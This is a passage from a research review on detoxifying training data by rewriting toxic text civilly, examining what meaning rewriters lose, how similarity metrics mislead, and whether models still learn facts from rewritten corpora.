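An attached insult and an evaluation can use the same word. Deleting "you moron" from the sentence about the bridge leaves a complete claim, but in "The mayor is a moron", the insult is the claim. "That moron of a mayor didn't close the bridge" still insults the mayor despite the negation, while "The mayor is not a moron" doesn't. Anderson and Lepore also distinguish "moron" from slurs, because using it doesn't necessarily demean a whole group.

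Making a harsh evaluation civil often weakens it. If the original insults the mayor's intelligence, "The mayor has poor judgement" is milder, while "The mayor is exceptionally stupid" is about as strong but still uncivil. Criticism of a decision is easier to rewrite without weakening it. For example, "The repair was an idiotic waste of money" can become "The repair cost far more than it was worth", which is just as damning.

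For a hateful claim, passing a toxicity test conflicts with staying close to the original. The sentence about the north bank may pass unchanged if the test covers only wording, but if it covers the belief, any text that passes must make a different claim. Shao and colleagues aimed to preserve the semantics of a collection of hate speech about social groups. Such a collection is bound to contain many hateful claims, and no rewriter could have both removed the toxicity from those and preserved their meaning.

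A developer can still remove the claim or report it as someone's belief: "The writer wanted to deny people from the north bank the vote because he believed they were born dishonest." This version records that someone held the belief without asserting it. Some unwelcome statements about groups don't need this treatment. "The north bank has more burglaries than the south bank" is civil and can be checked against police records, so softening it would destroy information.

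When a text reports offensive language, it matters who chose the slur. "Draco said that Hermione is a mudblood" leaves this unclear. Anderson and Lepore point out that Draco may have used the neutral term and the reporter may have chosen the slur. Quotation marks attribute the word to Draco, as in "Draco called Hermione a 'mudblood'." The description "Draco used a slur for muggle-borns" is nearly as informative, and news broadcasters use similar descriptions for the worst slurs. But a description like this doesn't suit a text about the word itself, such as a dictionary entry.

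### Offence without offensive words

Implicit toxicity is text that conveys contempt or prejudice without using an offensive word. Examples include the polite sentence about the north bank and "John is British but brave", which Anderson and Lepore discuss. The word "but" implies a contrast between being British and being brave. A rewriter can replace it with "and", which keeps both facts and removes the implication. "Hermione is one of those inferior muggle-borns" is harder to rewrite because the term for the group is already neutral and the claim of inferiority is what offends.

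Arnett and colleagues' collection of scored texts, ToxicCommons, uses a scale from 0 to 3 that can detect such sentences, because the annotators disregarded slurs and rated the belief each text expressed. A text scores 1 if it implies a prejudice, 2 if it states one clearly but without aggression, and 3 if it overtly promotes disenfranchising a group. The sentence about the north bank would therefore probably score 3 despite its politeness, while "A Limey designed the bridge" would probably score 0.

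This approach avoids some false alarms. In one set of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of a word that now often insults women, but there it always referred to female dogs or other animals. When they ran an existing web-text classifier on their old texts, it reacted to capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army".

Disregarding slurs makes sense if a slur adds no claim to the neutral word, as Frege thought, and Anderson and Lepore after him. Hom's account makes this a mistake, because it holds that the slur itself states a prejudice. Either way, a text that uses slurs but expresses no other prejudice can get a low score and stay in the corpus unchanged, and the model will learn the slurs from it.

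### Separating style from content inside a model

Style transfer means changing a text's style while keeping its content, and researchers designed many early programs for it to store the two separately. An encoder turned a sentence into a list of numbers, z, and a decoder wrote a new sentence from z and a label for the desired style. To remove the old style from z, researchers used adversarial training, in which they trained another program, the discriminator, to predict the style from z and trained the encoder to make those predictions fail.

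Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, tested whether adversarial training removes the style, in this case positive or negative sentiment. After training the encoder, they trained a new classifier of the same design as the discriminator to recover the sentiment from z. The first column below is the weight placed on fooling the discriminator during the encoder's training.

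| Weight | Accuracy of the discriminator during training | Accuracy of the fresh classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

At the highest weight, the discriminator did little better than chance, but the fresh classifier was still 85% accurate. A simple classifier that worked from the text reached 97.7%. Training had made the encoder's output hard for that one discriminator to classify, but had not removed the information.

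Subramanian and colleagues concluded that separation is neither easy nor necessary, and built a model without a discriminator. It learns by rewriting a sentence x from its own style y into another style ỹ, and then trying to recover x from the result. Training minimises

L = −λ₁ log p(x | e(x_c), y) − λ₂ log p(x | e(x̃), y), with x̃ = d(e(x), ỹ)

summed over the training sentences. Here e is the encoder, d is the decoder, and x_c is a copy of x with some words missing or out of order. The first term teaches the model to write fluent sentences in a given style. The second rewards rewrites that keep enough of the original for the model to reconstruct it. The old style can remain in z as long as the decoder overrides it. This model produced better rewrites than earlier ones that tried to separate style from content.

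The choice of sentiment as the attribute may explain part of the result. A restaurant review that calls the soup cold is negative because of a fact about the soup, so an encoder that removed all sentiment would have to remove the temperature too. Subramanian and colleagues define content as whatever does not depend on the chosen attribute, which for sentiment excludes much of what a review is about. When their model changed one post from relaxed to annoyed, it also changed what the writer was watching. Toxicity is probably also hard to separate from content in hateful claims, because the belief that makes the sentence toxic is also its content. It should be easier to separate when an insult is merely attached to a claim, but the experiment tested neither case.

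Researchers have since continued with both approaches. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey, describes systems that use one code for style and another for content, and are trained to keep information about each out of the other's code. The method in *Revision in Continuous Space* (2019) does not use adversarial training and can also control features such as sentence length. The large models that Jiang and colleagues and Maini and colleagues used for rewriting generate new text from a prompt, without a separate code for style. They can therefore change a sentence's claims along with its tone, and the method has no built-in way to flag sentences that cannot be made civil without changing their meaning.

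## What meaning goes missing in the paraphrase?

A civil rewrite can change who said something, how much a claim covers, which side the writer takes, details such as dates and numbers, and how strongly the writer feels. Some rewrites even reverse the original meaning. The usual automatic scores miss many of these changes because a rewrite on the same subject with similar words scores well even if its claim is different.

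### Five kinds of loss

Suppose a commenter writes, "Those clowns at the council say that two of the bridge's nine cables have snapped, and it's a disgrace." A faithful civil version is "The council says that two of the bridge's nine cables have snapped, which is disgraceful." Each rewrite in the table has one fault.

| Loss | What changes | Faulty rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Who said, did or believed something | "Two of the bridge's nine cables have snapped, which is disgraceful." |
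| Scope | How much a claim covers | "The council says that the bridge's cables have snapped, which is disgraceful." |
| Stance | Which side the writer takes | "The council says that two of the bridge's nine cables have snapped, and it is handling the matter well." |
| Detail | Names, numbers, dates and other particulars | "The council says that the bridge has some damage, which is disgraceful." |
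| Force | How strongly the writer feels or claims something | "The council says that two of the bridge's nine cables have snapped, which is not ideal." |

Some loss of force is deliberate, since contempt is a strong feeling. Lost detail leaves the new model knowing less but teaches it nothing false. Errors of attribution, scope and stance are more harmful in training data, because the rewrite still reads as a definite statement. For example, if the council is wrong about the cables, the first rewrite is false, even though the commenter reported the council correctly.

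### How the automatic scores work

Researchers usually give each rewrite three scores. One classifier judges whether it is civil, another judges whether it is fluent, and an embedding model measures its similarity to the original. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with related content get similar lists. If the original has embedding u and the rewrite has embedding v, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

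cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

A sentence and its negation can have embeddings that point in almost the same direction. The simplest embedding counts words. With the word list "the, bridge, is, safe, not", the sentence "The bridge is safe" becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and "The bridge is not safe" becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Their cosine similarity is 4/(√4 × √5), or about 0.89. "You can cross it without worry" shares no words with "The bridge is safe", so their similarity would be 0 even though they mean nearly the same thing.

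A modern embedding model would recognise that paraphrase, but it can still give too little weight to "not". Logacheva and colleagues used a model trained to score paraphrases as more similar than other sentence pairs. If most of the other pairs are about unrelated subjects, a model can do well by recognising the subject, without learning much about whether a sentence affirms or denies something. One of their test sentences complained crudely about the economies of Venezuela and Iraq. ParaGeDi's version calls them "still intact", which keeps the subject but reverses the judgement.

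To compare programs, researchers multiply the three scores and average the result over the n test sentences. Yu and colleagues define this joint score as

J = (1/n) Σ civil(yᵢ) × sim(xᵢ, yᵢ) × fluent(yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an original, yᵢ is its rewrite, and the civil and fluent scores are either 0 or 1. Multiplying prevents a program from winning by copying its input. A copy has a similarity of 1, but it is still toxic, and copying got a joint score of only 0.02 in the ParaDetox test. However, if a rewrite is civil and fluent, its joint score is simply its similarity, so the product does nothing to correct a misleading similarity score.

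The ParaDetox results show how misleading average similarity can be. The table compares it with the share of 200 rewrites that human judges said kept the original meaning. ParaNMT is an existing collection of paraphrases from which the researchers selected toxic sentences with civil counterparts.

| Program | Average similarity | Meaning kept, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting swearwords | 0.93 | 44.5% |
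| BART trained on ParaDetox | 0.86 | 92.5% |
| BART trained on pairs from ParaNMT | 0.81 | 70.5% |
| CondBERT | 0.77 | 25% |
| ParaGeDi | 0.71 | 41.5% |

Deleting swearwords gives the highest similarity to the original because it changes the least, but the deleted word is often the main point of the sentence. The civil versions written by people averaged 0.77 in similarity, the same as CondBERT's. Other people had checked that the human-written versions kept the meaning, whereas CondBERT's versions usually did not keep it.

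A program can score higher than people on similarity to the original text without preserving more of its meaning. An unchanged copy would score 100 out of 100, so a score above the human level may only mean that the program changed fewer words. Yu and colleagues conclude that their trained model preserves meaning better than people do, because its rewrites averaged 82.4 and the human ones averaged 77.3. Another program in their comparison, YOPO, scored 89.4, but a classifier found about 18% of its rewrites still toxic.

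The same problem makes it hard to interpret the similarity of 0.845 to 0.869 that Shao and colleagues report for HSPD. They used a different embedding model, so their figures aren't comparable with those in the table. A useful benchmark would be the similarity their model gives to a sentence and its negation. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis lacks systematic human evaluation, and that rewriting can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and rhetorical expression. Losing sarcasm does the most harm to training data, because it can reverse the meaning of a claim.

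### What human judges found

People are better judges of meaning than a similarity score, but they don't always agree. In the ParaDetox test, three researchers judged each rewrite, and their agreement about meaning was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their judgments of meaning correlated only moderately with the similarity scores, and the human and automatic joint scores hardly correlated.

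Judges who can only answer yes or no also approve rewrites that lose a little meaning. In one accepted ParaDetox pair, "so why would anyone believe this moron?" became "so why would anyone believe this person?" The rewrite drops the original's reason for disbelief, which is that the person is stupid. The share of rewrites that judges approve is therefore probably higher than the share that keeps every claim.

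These ratings also leave out the hardest sentences, the 40% for which crowd workers produced no acceptable rewrite. If none of those has a faithful civil version, BART would keep the meaning of only about 56% of all the toxic sentences (0.60 × 0.925). That estimate is pessimistic because workers could also skip a sentence if it was meaningless or not offensive, and the researchers discarded rewrites when they were less than 90% confident in the checkers' combined verdict.

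The share of sentences that people could rewrite varied between languages in TextDetox, a competition for detoxification programs. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes the data preparation for nine languages. Of 2,328 Hindi posts labelled offensive or profane, but not hate speech, a researcher marked 1,007 (43%) as possible to rewrite. The rest included duplicates and very short posts as well as sentences with no civil version. In Chinese, 349 of 1,380 comments (25%) were either harmless or impossible to rewrite.

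For the final ranking in 2024, crowd workers compared originals and rewrites for 100 sentences in each language. They judged which text was more offensive, whether the two had similar meanings, and whether each was understandable and correct. In *SomethingAwful at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, Pletenev (2024) reports the joint scores for his winning entry and several simpler methods. His entry used Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters for every language except Amharic. The last column averages his figures for the other eight languages.

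| Source of the rewrites | English | Other eight languages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Winning entry | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| mT5, a small multilingual model | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| BART, with translation into and out of English where needed | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The winning entry scored close to the human rewrites in English and higher than them in German (0.89 against 0.71), but much lower in Chinese (0.53 against 0.93). A developer with a multilingual corpus can't assume that a rewriter tested in English works equally well in other languages.

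Deleting words did much better here than in the ParaDetox test, where people fully approved of only 21% of the results. One likely reason is the competition's more lenient scoring, which gave a rewrite full marks for civility if it was less offensive than the original and full marks for fluency if it was at least as fluent. The 2025 competition added six languages and used a language model as a judge alongside the automatic scores. Such a judge can detect a dropped "not", but it may miss the same errors as the rewriter if the two models are similar.

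### Two arguments on 4chan

Jiang and colleagues publish three exchanges from 4chan beside the versions that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote with their GDR prompt. They chose relatively mild examples, and three are too few to estimate an error rate. But two of them contain nearly every kind of loss. (The third, about Brexit, raises questions of certainty that a later section covers.)

In the first exchange, one person accuses another of wanting immigration, and the other answers sarcastically.

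| Original | Rewrite | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| "you want to be swarmed by foreigners" | "you are concerned about immigration" | Stance |
| "LDP voters are [insult] just like the greens" | "You believe that LDP voters and Green party voters hold similar views" | Attribution |
| "Oh yeah right" | "I understand your concern" | Stance |
| "foreigners built this country" | Immigrants "have historically contributed to the development of this nation" | Force |
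| "flooding us with fake refugees" | "the current situation with refugees" | Detail |
| "giving them welfare" | "welfare programs" | Detail |

The first change reverses the other person's position. The original writer worries about immigration and accuses the other person of welcoming it, but the rewrite attributes the worry to the person he accuses. It also attributes his opinion of the two parties' voters to that person, and turns it from an insult into a claim that the voters agree about immigration. A civil version could have kept the accusation: "You seem to want mass immigration, even if it destroys our national identity."

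The rewrite drops the reply's sarcasm and begins with sympathy, although the prompt includes instructions to add no opinions and use a colloquial tone. It also lists "Slavic, Chinese, and other European countries", which wrongly groups China with Europe. The paper covers the original slurs with asterisks, so a reader cannot tell whether the 4chan user or Gemini introduced this mistake, but a model trained on the rewrite may learn it either way.

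Dropping "fake" is harder to judge. The claim that the refugees are not genuine may be false, and a developer may be glad to lose it, but without it readers can't tell what the writer objects to. "The current situation" could mean that too many refugees are arriving or that the country treats them badly. The paraphrase "I don't think these people are real refugees" is civil, keeps the claim, and shows that it is one person's opinion.

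The second exchange is about motors. The first message has nothing offensive in it. It says that "the most efficient electric motors" don't hold a candle to diesel for torque, or turning force, and adds "maybe in another few years". The rewrite says that electric motors in general produce less torque than diesel ones, "but the technology is improving rapidly". This one sentence changes in three ways:

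- **Scope:** a claim about the most efficient electric motors becomes a claim about all of them. The wider claim is more likely to be false, because any electric motor with enough torque disproves it.
- **Force:** "do not hold a candle to" implies a large gap, while "don't produce as much" is true of even a tiny one.
- **Certainty:** the writer thought electric motors might catch up in a few years. The rewrite states as a fact that they are improving fast.

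The original reply insults "both of you" and tells them to study motor theory. The rewritten reply disagrees with "your assessment", which drops the second target. That loss is trivial, and the rest of the reply is a reasonable civil version. The rewrite does more damage to the first message, which was harmless and would have been left alone by a pipeline that rewrote only offensive messages.

### What the lynching postcard lost

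Similarity scores do not show which facts a rewrite has dropped or added. A stricter method is to list the claims in both texts and calculate two shares:

coverage = claims in both texts / claims in the original

support = claims in both texts / claims in the rewrite

Dropping a fact lowers coverage, and adding one lowers support. The postcard caption that Maini and colleagues turned into a parent-child conversation is a good test because it is short and makes about seven claims.

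| Claim in the original caption | Opening of the rewritten conversation |
|---|---|
| The postcard shows a lynching | Kept |
| The lynching took place in 1920 | "a long time ago" |
| It took place in Duluth, Minnesota | "our country" |
| There were three victims | "some people" |
| The victims were Black | Missing, though the parent says that lynchings often had to do with racism |
| Two victims were hanging and the third was on the ground | People hanging, with trees added |
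| Postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs | Missing |

The paraphrase fully preserves only one of the seven claims, so coverage is about 14%. Maini and colleagues print only the opening of the conversation, so later lines may restore some of the other six. The paraphrase also adds trees, which reduces support.

The most important detail missing from the rewrite may be the souvenirs. Their popularity shows that many people who took no part in a lynching were willing to buy a picture of one. The parent instead blames "some people" who did hurtful things, which makes the violence sound like the work of a few. The rewrite condemns lynching more explicitly than the caption does, but it shows less clearly how widely people accepted it.

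The rule that each sentence must be safe on its own probably contributed to these omissions, because it is hard to write a safe sentence about two men hanging and a third on the ground. The format also matters, because a parent talking to a young child would leave out most of these facts.

### When the rewrite says the opposite

Some reversals are accidents, as when HSPD turned a complaint about foreigners into "Foreigners just don't bother me". Others follow from the task. Arnett and colleagues report that when a text contains nothing except a toxic belief, Llama 3.1 rewrites the whole text "in an anti-toxic manner", so a text promoting a prejudice becomes one opposing it. They call these the most interesting results of the rewriting step but don't say how common they are.

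A reversal is especially misleading in a historical corpus. Suppose a newspaper printed an editorial in 1885 demanding that the town expel its Chinese residents, and the rewriter turns it into a plea to welcome them. Because Llama also has to keep the original style, the new text may still read like an editorial from 1885. A model trained on many such texts would get a false picture of what newspapers published then. Removing the editorial would lose part of the record without adding a false document to it.

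A developer could search Llama's lists of changes for reversed claims, then either remove those texts or reword them to present the belief as the writer's own. This depends on Llama describing its changes accurately. It would be safer to have a separate model compare the original with the paraphrase.

### Loss of dialect

Rewriters also tend to replace dialect and informal spelling with standard language. The ParaDetox workers often made wording more formal, and Gemini did the same to the 4chan messages. "Go study up on electric motor theory" became "I would suggest further research on electric motor theory."

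In the HSPD rewrites, the ratio of different words to total words fell from 0.0513 to 0.0453, while the average text grew from 34.0 to 35.6 words, which implies that the rewritten collection contains about 8% fewer different words. Shao and colleagues attribute the narrower vocabulary to the loss of rare toxic words and "non-standard spellings". They treat this as an improvement in quality, but a non-standard spelling can be a deliberate representation of dialect as well as a typing error. None of these studies measured the loss of dialect separately.

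Dialect grammar can carry meaning that a paraphrase loses. In African-American English, "The bridge be closed" means that the bridge is usually or repeatedly closed. A rewriter that corrects it to "The bridge is closed" changes the meaning to closed now. The two sentences differ by only one short word, so they would probably still get a high similarity score.

The fluency scores make the problem worse. The ParaDetox test measured fluency with a classifier trained on sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or unacceptable, and such a classifier may well reject a dialect's grammar. In the TextDetox competition, a rewrite lost marks for fluency only if judges found it less fluent than the original. A program could therefore turn every sentence into standard language without losing fluency marks, and it might gain some.

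### Rewriting a text more than once

A text may go through several rewrites before a model learns from it, and small changes can add up. For example, one developer might publish a civil version of a corpus, and another might paraphrase that version to improve its style. If each rewrite keeps a given claim with probability q, and the errors are independent, the claim survives n rewrites with probability qⁿ. For q = 0.925, BART's success rate in the ParaDetox test, this is 79% after three rewrites and 68% after five. The real loss may be smaller, because the next rewriter has less reason to change a text that is already civil and plain.

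The TextDetox results suggest that adding translation steps can badly damage rewrites. BART rewrote the English sentences directly and scored 0.73. In the other languages, a program translated each sentence into English and translated BART's version back, and the average score was only 0.37, compared with 0.57 for simply deleting offensive words. The joint score also covers civility and fluency, so not all of the drop is lost meaning, and today's translation models are better. Still, a developer who avoids refusals by translating English text into Chinese and back, as Im and colleagues propose, should check the meaning of the final version.

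That check has to use the original text. A similarity of 0.869, the highest average reported for HSPD, corresponds to an angle of about 30 degrees between two embeddings. A text could be rewritten three times with this similarity at each step and still end up far from the original. Its final similarity to the original would be about 0.66 (0.869³) if each rewrite moved the embedding in a new direction, and close to 0 if all three moved it in the same direction, because the angles would add up to almost 90 degrees. A pipeline that compares each version only with the previous one would report 0.869 each time and miss this drift.

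## Do models still learn the facts from rewritten text?

Models can learn facts from rewritten text, and they learn a fact better when it appears in several wordings. It is less clear how well they learn facts that appear only in toxic text. The closest test used messages from 4chan, but many of its questions asked about common knowledge, and it did not include a model trained on the original messages.

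### The 4chan quiz

Jiang and colleagues tested whether 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages still contained useful knowledge after Gemini 1.5 Pro had rewritten them. They fine-tuned Flash 8B, a small Gemini model, on the rewrites and gave it 5,000 of the quiz questions that 1.5 Pro had produced along with the rewrites. It answered 92% correctly.

The model already answered 88% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning, according to an unsigned online summary of the paper by Jiang and colleagues. Fine-tuning therefore added four percentage points, or 200 questions, a third of the 600 the model had got wrong. With this many questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gain.

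Some of the gain may come from style instead of knowledge, because fine-tuning also changed how the model writes. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to recognize 4% of the original model's responses as machine-written, compared with 31% of the fine-tuned model's. A model that has picked up the short, blunt style of a message board may match one-word reference answers more often without having learned any new facts.

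The six questions that the paper prints also suggest that the quiz is a poor test of what the messages contained.

| Question | Expected answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Is recreational marijuana legal in California? | Yes | Common knowledge |
| Is the weather in California generally considered good? | Yes | Common knowledge |
| Did California recently implement stricter gun control measures? | Yes | Depends on the date |
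| Is mining a renewable resource extraction process? | No | Needs no information from the messages |
| Where do multinational mining companies operate? | Africa | Many other answers are correct |
| What restaurant has the Grand Slam menu? | Denny's | Common knowledge |

Four of the six are yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. The question about mining companies comes from a message predicting that they would move to Africa if a tax returned. The expected answer is "Africa", so a model trained on the rewrite might score better than a well-informed model that answers "Australia". The question about Denny's comes from a message insulting a novelist by saying the novelist's books had as much insight as the restaurant's menu. It tests the background to the insult, not the opinion of the novelist.

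These problems arise partly because the prompt had Gemini list the true facts in each exchange. Gemini is likely to leave out facts it hasn't learned, and a smaller model from the same family has probably already learned many of the facts Gemini lists.

The same list also guided the rewriting, so the quiz covers only facts that the rewrite was meant to preserve. If an exchange contains ten facts and Gemini lists six, a model could get every question right even if the rewrite lost the other four.

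The comparison also lacks two models that would make the 92% easier to interpret. One would be trained on the original messages. If it had scored 97%, rewriting would have lost more than half of the available gain, but if it had scored 92%, rewriting would have lost nothing the quiz could detect. The other would be trained only on the messages that a toxicity filter would keep. If it had also scored 92%, there would be no sign that rewriting the toxic messages added any knowledge.

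### The company experiment

Jiang and colleagues did make this kind of comparison in an experiment on private information. They had Gemini invent 10,000 companies, each with a current chief executive and a named successor. They treated the current executive as public information and the successor as private. A program turned the records into pairs of questions and answers, with questions such as "Who is the incoming CEO of HydroMotion Inc.?"

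They then fine-tuned a small Gemini model on three versions of this material: the original, one in which a commercial service redacted personal information, and one in which a model rewrote the private details and was supposed to leave the rest alone. The table shows the share of questions that each fine-tuned model answered correctly.

| Training data | Public facts | Private facts |
|---|---|---|
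| Original | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| After redaction | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| After rewriting | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The redaction service looked for people's names and did not distinguish public from private ones, so it destroyed the answers to both kinds of question. Rewriting kept most of the public facts. The share it retained can be written as

R = (A_rewritten − A_removed) / (A_original − A_removed)

where each A is a model's accuracy on the public facts. Here R is 0.25/0.32, or about 78%. The same calculation is impossible for the 4chan quiz, because it lacks both the original and the removed scores.

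The missing 22% may come from accidental changes to public details. In one published example, the rewriter changed "Anantara Consulting" to "Anantara-Consulting". That change is trivial, but a similar one in a chief executive's name would make the answer wrong. Some of the gap may also be due to chance, since the paper gives one figure per model and no range across training runs.

This experiment tests learning better than the 4chan quiz does because the companies are fictional, so the models had to get the facts from the training data. The redacted version is a reasonable stand-in for removal because deleting the records would also have left nothing to learn.

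But the task was easier than detoxification in two ways. The public and private names were in separate fields, so a rewriter could change one without touching the other. That is like removing an insult attached to a fact, but unlike rewriting "The mayor is a moron", where the insult is the claim. The models also trained on questions and answers in the same form as the test, whereas the 4chan model had to answer questions about facts that appeared in its training data as conversation.

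The rewriting also had a side effect that the private score of 0.00 does not show. The prompt forbade generic placeholders and required realistic replacements, so Anantara Consulting's incoming chief executive changed from Samuel Chen to Isabella Rodriguez. A model trained on this text may confidently name the wrong person. Inventing a name helps protect privacy, but a rewriter that treated offensive claims the same way would fill a corpus with false claims.

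### Restating a fact in several ways

Most evidence on how rewriting affects recall comes from ordinary text. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) describes a test in which a Llama model learned each fact about a company from the original statement plus up to five paraphrases. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases and began to level off at about three.

Repeating the same sentence is less effective than training on varied examples. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on repeated statements of a new fact. The model could learn to recite the fact without learning to use it flexibly. Training for 192 steps instead of 24 did not improve its answers to questions that required applying the fact, combining it with others or reasoning about what would follow if things were different. With 24 varied examples over the same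 192 steps, the accuracy gap shrank to 5.4 percentage points.

For example, a model that has only seen "The bridge closed in 2019" may complete that sentence correctly but fail to infer that nobody could drive across the bridge in 2020. From "Drivers have had to take another route since the bridge closed in 2019", it can also learn to connect the closure with its effect on drivers.

Replacing each toxic passage with one civil version doesn't provide this variety, because the corpus still states each fact the same number of times. A developer would have to write several versions of each passage to get the benefit, which is practical if only a small part of the corpus is toxic. If 3% of the corpus is flagged and the rewriter is as large as the model being trained, writing one version of each flagged passage takes compute equal to about 2% of the training run. Writing three versions takes about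 4%, if the rewriter reads each original only once. Training on the two extra versions adds about 6%.

Training on several rewrites of the same text can also reinforce a mistake. If the original is "The council says that two cables have snapped" and all three rewrites leave out the council, the model will be trained on three unqualified claims that the cables have snapped. Rewriting the original independently each time is safer than paraphrasing a single civil version, because the paraphrases would all repeat any error in that version.

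Training on one civil version several times requires less rewriting than producing several versions, but how well it works depends on the subject. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares repeated text with the same amount of unique text. Repeated mathematics was nearly as good as new mathematics. For Wikipedia-style text, two passes raised the loss only slightly, but heavier repetition raised it substantially. The Wikipedia-style result is more relevant here because encyclopaedic text is closer than mathematics to the knowledge that rewriting is supposed to save. However, both results concern average loss, so they do not show how many individual facts the models learned.

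### How much rephrasing leaves out

Developers also rephrase ordinary web pages to improve their quality and get more training data from them. WRAP, an early method from 2024, used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite pages in the style of Wikipedia. A later method, ReWire, used a 70-billion-parameter model that reasoned about each page before rewriting it. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) compared both with a small rephraser they had trained to stay close to the original.

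They trained the rephraser by reinforcement learning, with rewards for higher quality, similar meaning, the same structure and a length of no more than 1.25 times the original. A rewrite earns the full reward for meaning if its similarity score is at least 0.65 and none otherwise, so raising the score from 0.66 to 0.95 earns nothing more. None of the rewards checks individual facts.

Yu and Xiong separately compared the key points in 30,000 original texts with those in the rewrites. RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the points and omitted or contradicted the other 5%. RePro left out up to 92% fewer points than the two older methods. If it left out 4%, the worse of the other two left out about half. Telling a large model to rewrite a page therefore doesn't guarantee that the facts will survive, even when the page isn't offensive.

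To test how rewriting affects knowledge, Yu and Xiong trained models on original pages alone or on equal amounts of original and rewritten text. Models of the same size processed the same number of tokens. The table gives their average scores on five tests of world knowledge, where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The RePro figures are for a rephraser with 1 billion parameters.

| Training text | 0.4-billion-parameter model | 1.4-billion-parameter model | 2.8-billion-parameter model |
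|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages only | 0.201 | 0.287 | 0.365 |
| Original pages and WRAP | 0.201 | 0.276 | 0.353 |
| Original pages and ReWire | 0.212 | 0.312 | 0.377 |
| Original pages and RePro | 0.221 | 0.298 | 0.372 |

Adding rewritten text made little difference to world knowledge in most cases. WRAP lowered the score slightly in the two larger models, while ReWire and RePro raised it. Training on original pages alone repeated each page about four times, compared with about twice for the mixed text, so some of the gain might come from having more unique text. But Yu and Xiong also trained the two smaller models on twice as many original pages, by accepting lower-quality ones, and this did not help. The model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 0.283.

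ReWire left out more key points than RePro but scored higher in the two larger models. Its advantages included a much larger rewriter and text from a different sample of pages. The result also shows a limit of general knowledge tests. They mostly cover facts that appear on many pages, so a model can do well on them even if the rewriter dropped the detail that made a particular page worth keeping.

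All of these models also trained on original pages, and the rewriters did not have to remove anything the writer meant. A rewriter that must remove offensive content will probably do worse than 95%. The opening of the lynching conversation preserved only one of the caption's seven claims, although that is a single example chosen to illustrate a different aim.

### The missing experiment

The strongest argument for rewriting is that it can preserve facts that appear only in toxic text, but ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to detect their loss. Suppose a classifier flags 3% of a corpus, and 5% of the facts in that portion appear nowhere else. If facts are spread evenly, removing the flagged text loses 0.15% of all facts in the corpus. On a test of 10,000 questions drawn evenly from the corpus, only about 15 would depend on the removed text. For the same reason, the MMLU scores of models trained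 on HSPD's rewrites, covered in the next section, are limited evidence of whether rewriting preserves these facts.

Even filtering a whole subject out of the training data doesn't eliminate a model's knowledge of it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data and trained models from scratch. Accuracy relative to chance on questions about harmful uses fell by 33%, while useful abilities remained intact. A toxicity filter selects text by tone, so it should leave even more information about any given subject in the corpus.

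A decisive experiment would therefore use facts that appear nowhere else. Researchers could invent 4,000 facts about fictional towns, companies and people, and randomly assign half to toxic passages and half to civil ones. Every model would train on the same civil passages, to check that they all learn equally well from unaltered text. The dataset in *FictionalQA* (2025), made for studying how models memorise and acquire knowledge, could be a starting point.

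Each fact should appear in 5, 20 or 80 differently worded passages, because small models often need many examples to learn a fact. The toxic passages should include insults attached to the facts, slurs, harsh evaluations and sarcasm, so that the researchers can see which kinds of sentence lose their facts. They would then train four models on the same corpus. For each model, they would treat the planted passages the same way as the corpus's own toxic text.

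| Model | Flagged text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Unchanged | Shows how many of the facts a model can learn from the originals |
| Removed | Deleted | Shows the effect of ordinary filtering |
| Size-matched | Deleted, with new civil text of the same length in its place | Separates the loss of facts from the loss of data |
| Rewritten | One civil version of each passage | Shows how many facts survive rewriting |

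The size-matched model matters because Prabhumoye and colleagues got different results when they deleted toxic text and when they replaced it. The replacement should be new text if possible. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that the cost of repetition depends on

z = (R − 1) × N / U

where R is the number of passes over the data, N is the size of the model and U is the amount of unique text. (This R is unrelated to the share of facts retained.) For a model with 1 billion parameters, four passes over 5 billion tokens give a z of 0.6. Filling a 3% gap in a corpus of 20 billion tokens with repeated text gives only about 0.0016. If the formula holds for such partial repeats, a small amount of repetition would do little harm, but researchers should still report it.

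People should write the quiz from the original passages before they are rewritten. Any facts lost in rewriting would then count against the rewriter, which they didn't in the 4chan experiment. Some questions should require the model to use a fact, and others should ask who made a claim or how broadly the claim applies. Graders should also count answers that match an error in the rewrite, because teaching a model something false is worse than not teaching it the fact.

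GDR's instruction to preserve true facts would be unsuitable for the rewriting prompt, because a rewriter might recognise the planted facts as fictional and leave them out. The paraphrasing prompt in *KItCAT* (2026) is a better template because it forbids adding, altering or removing any factual information. It also requires keeping the original tone, so a developer would have to change that instruction.

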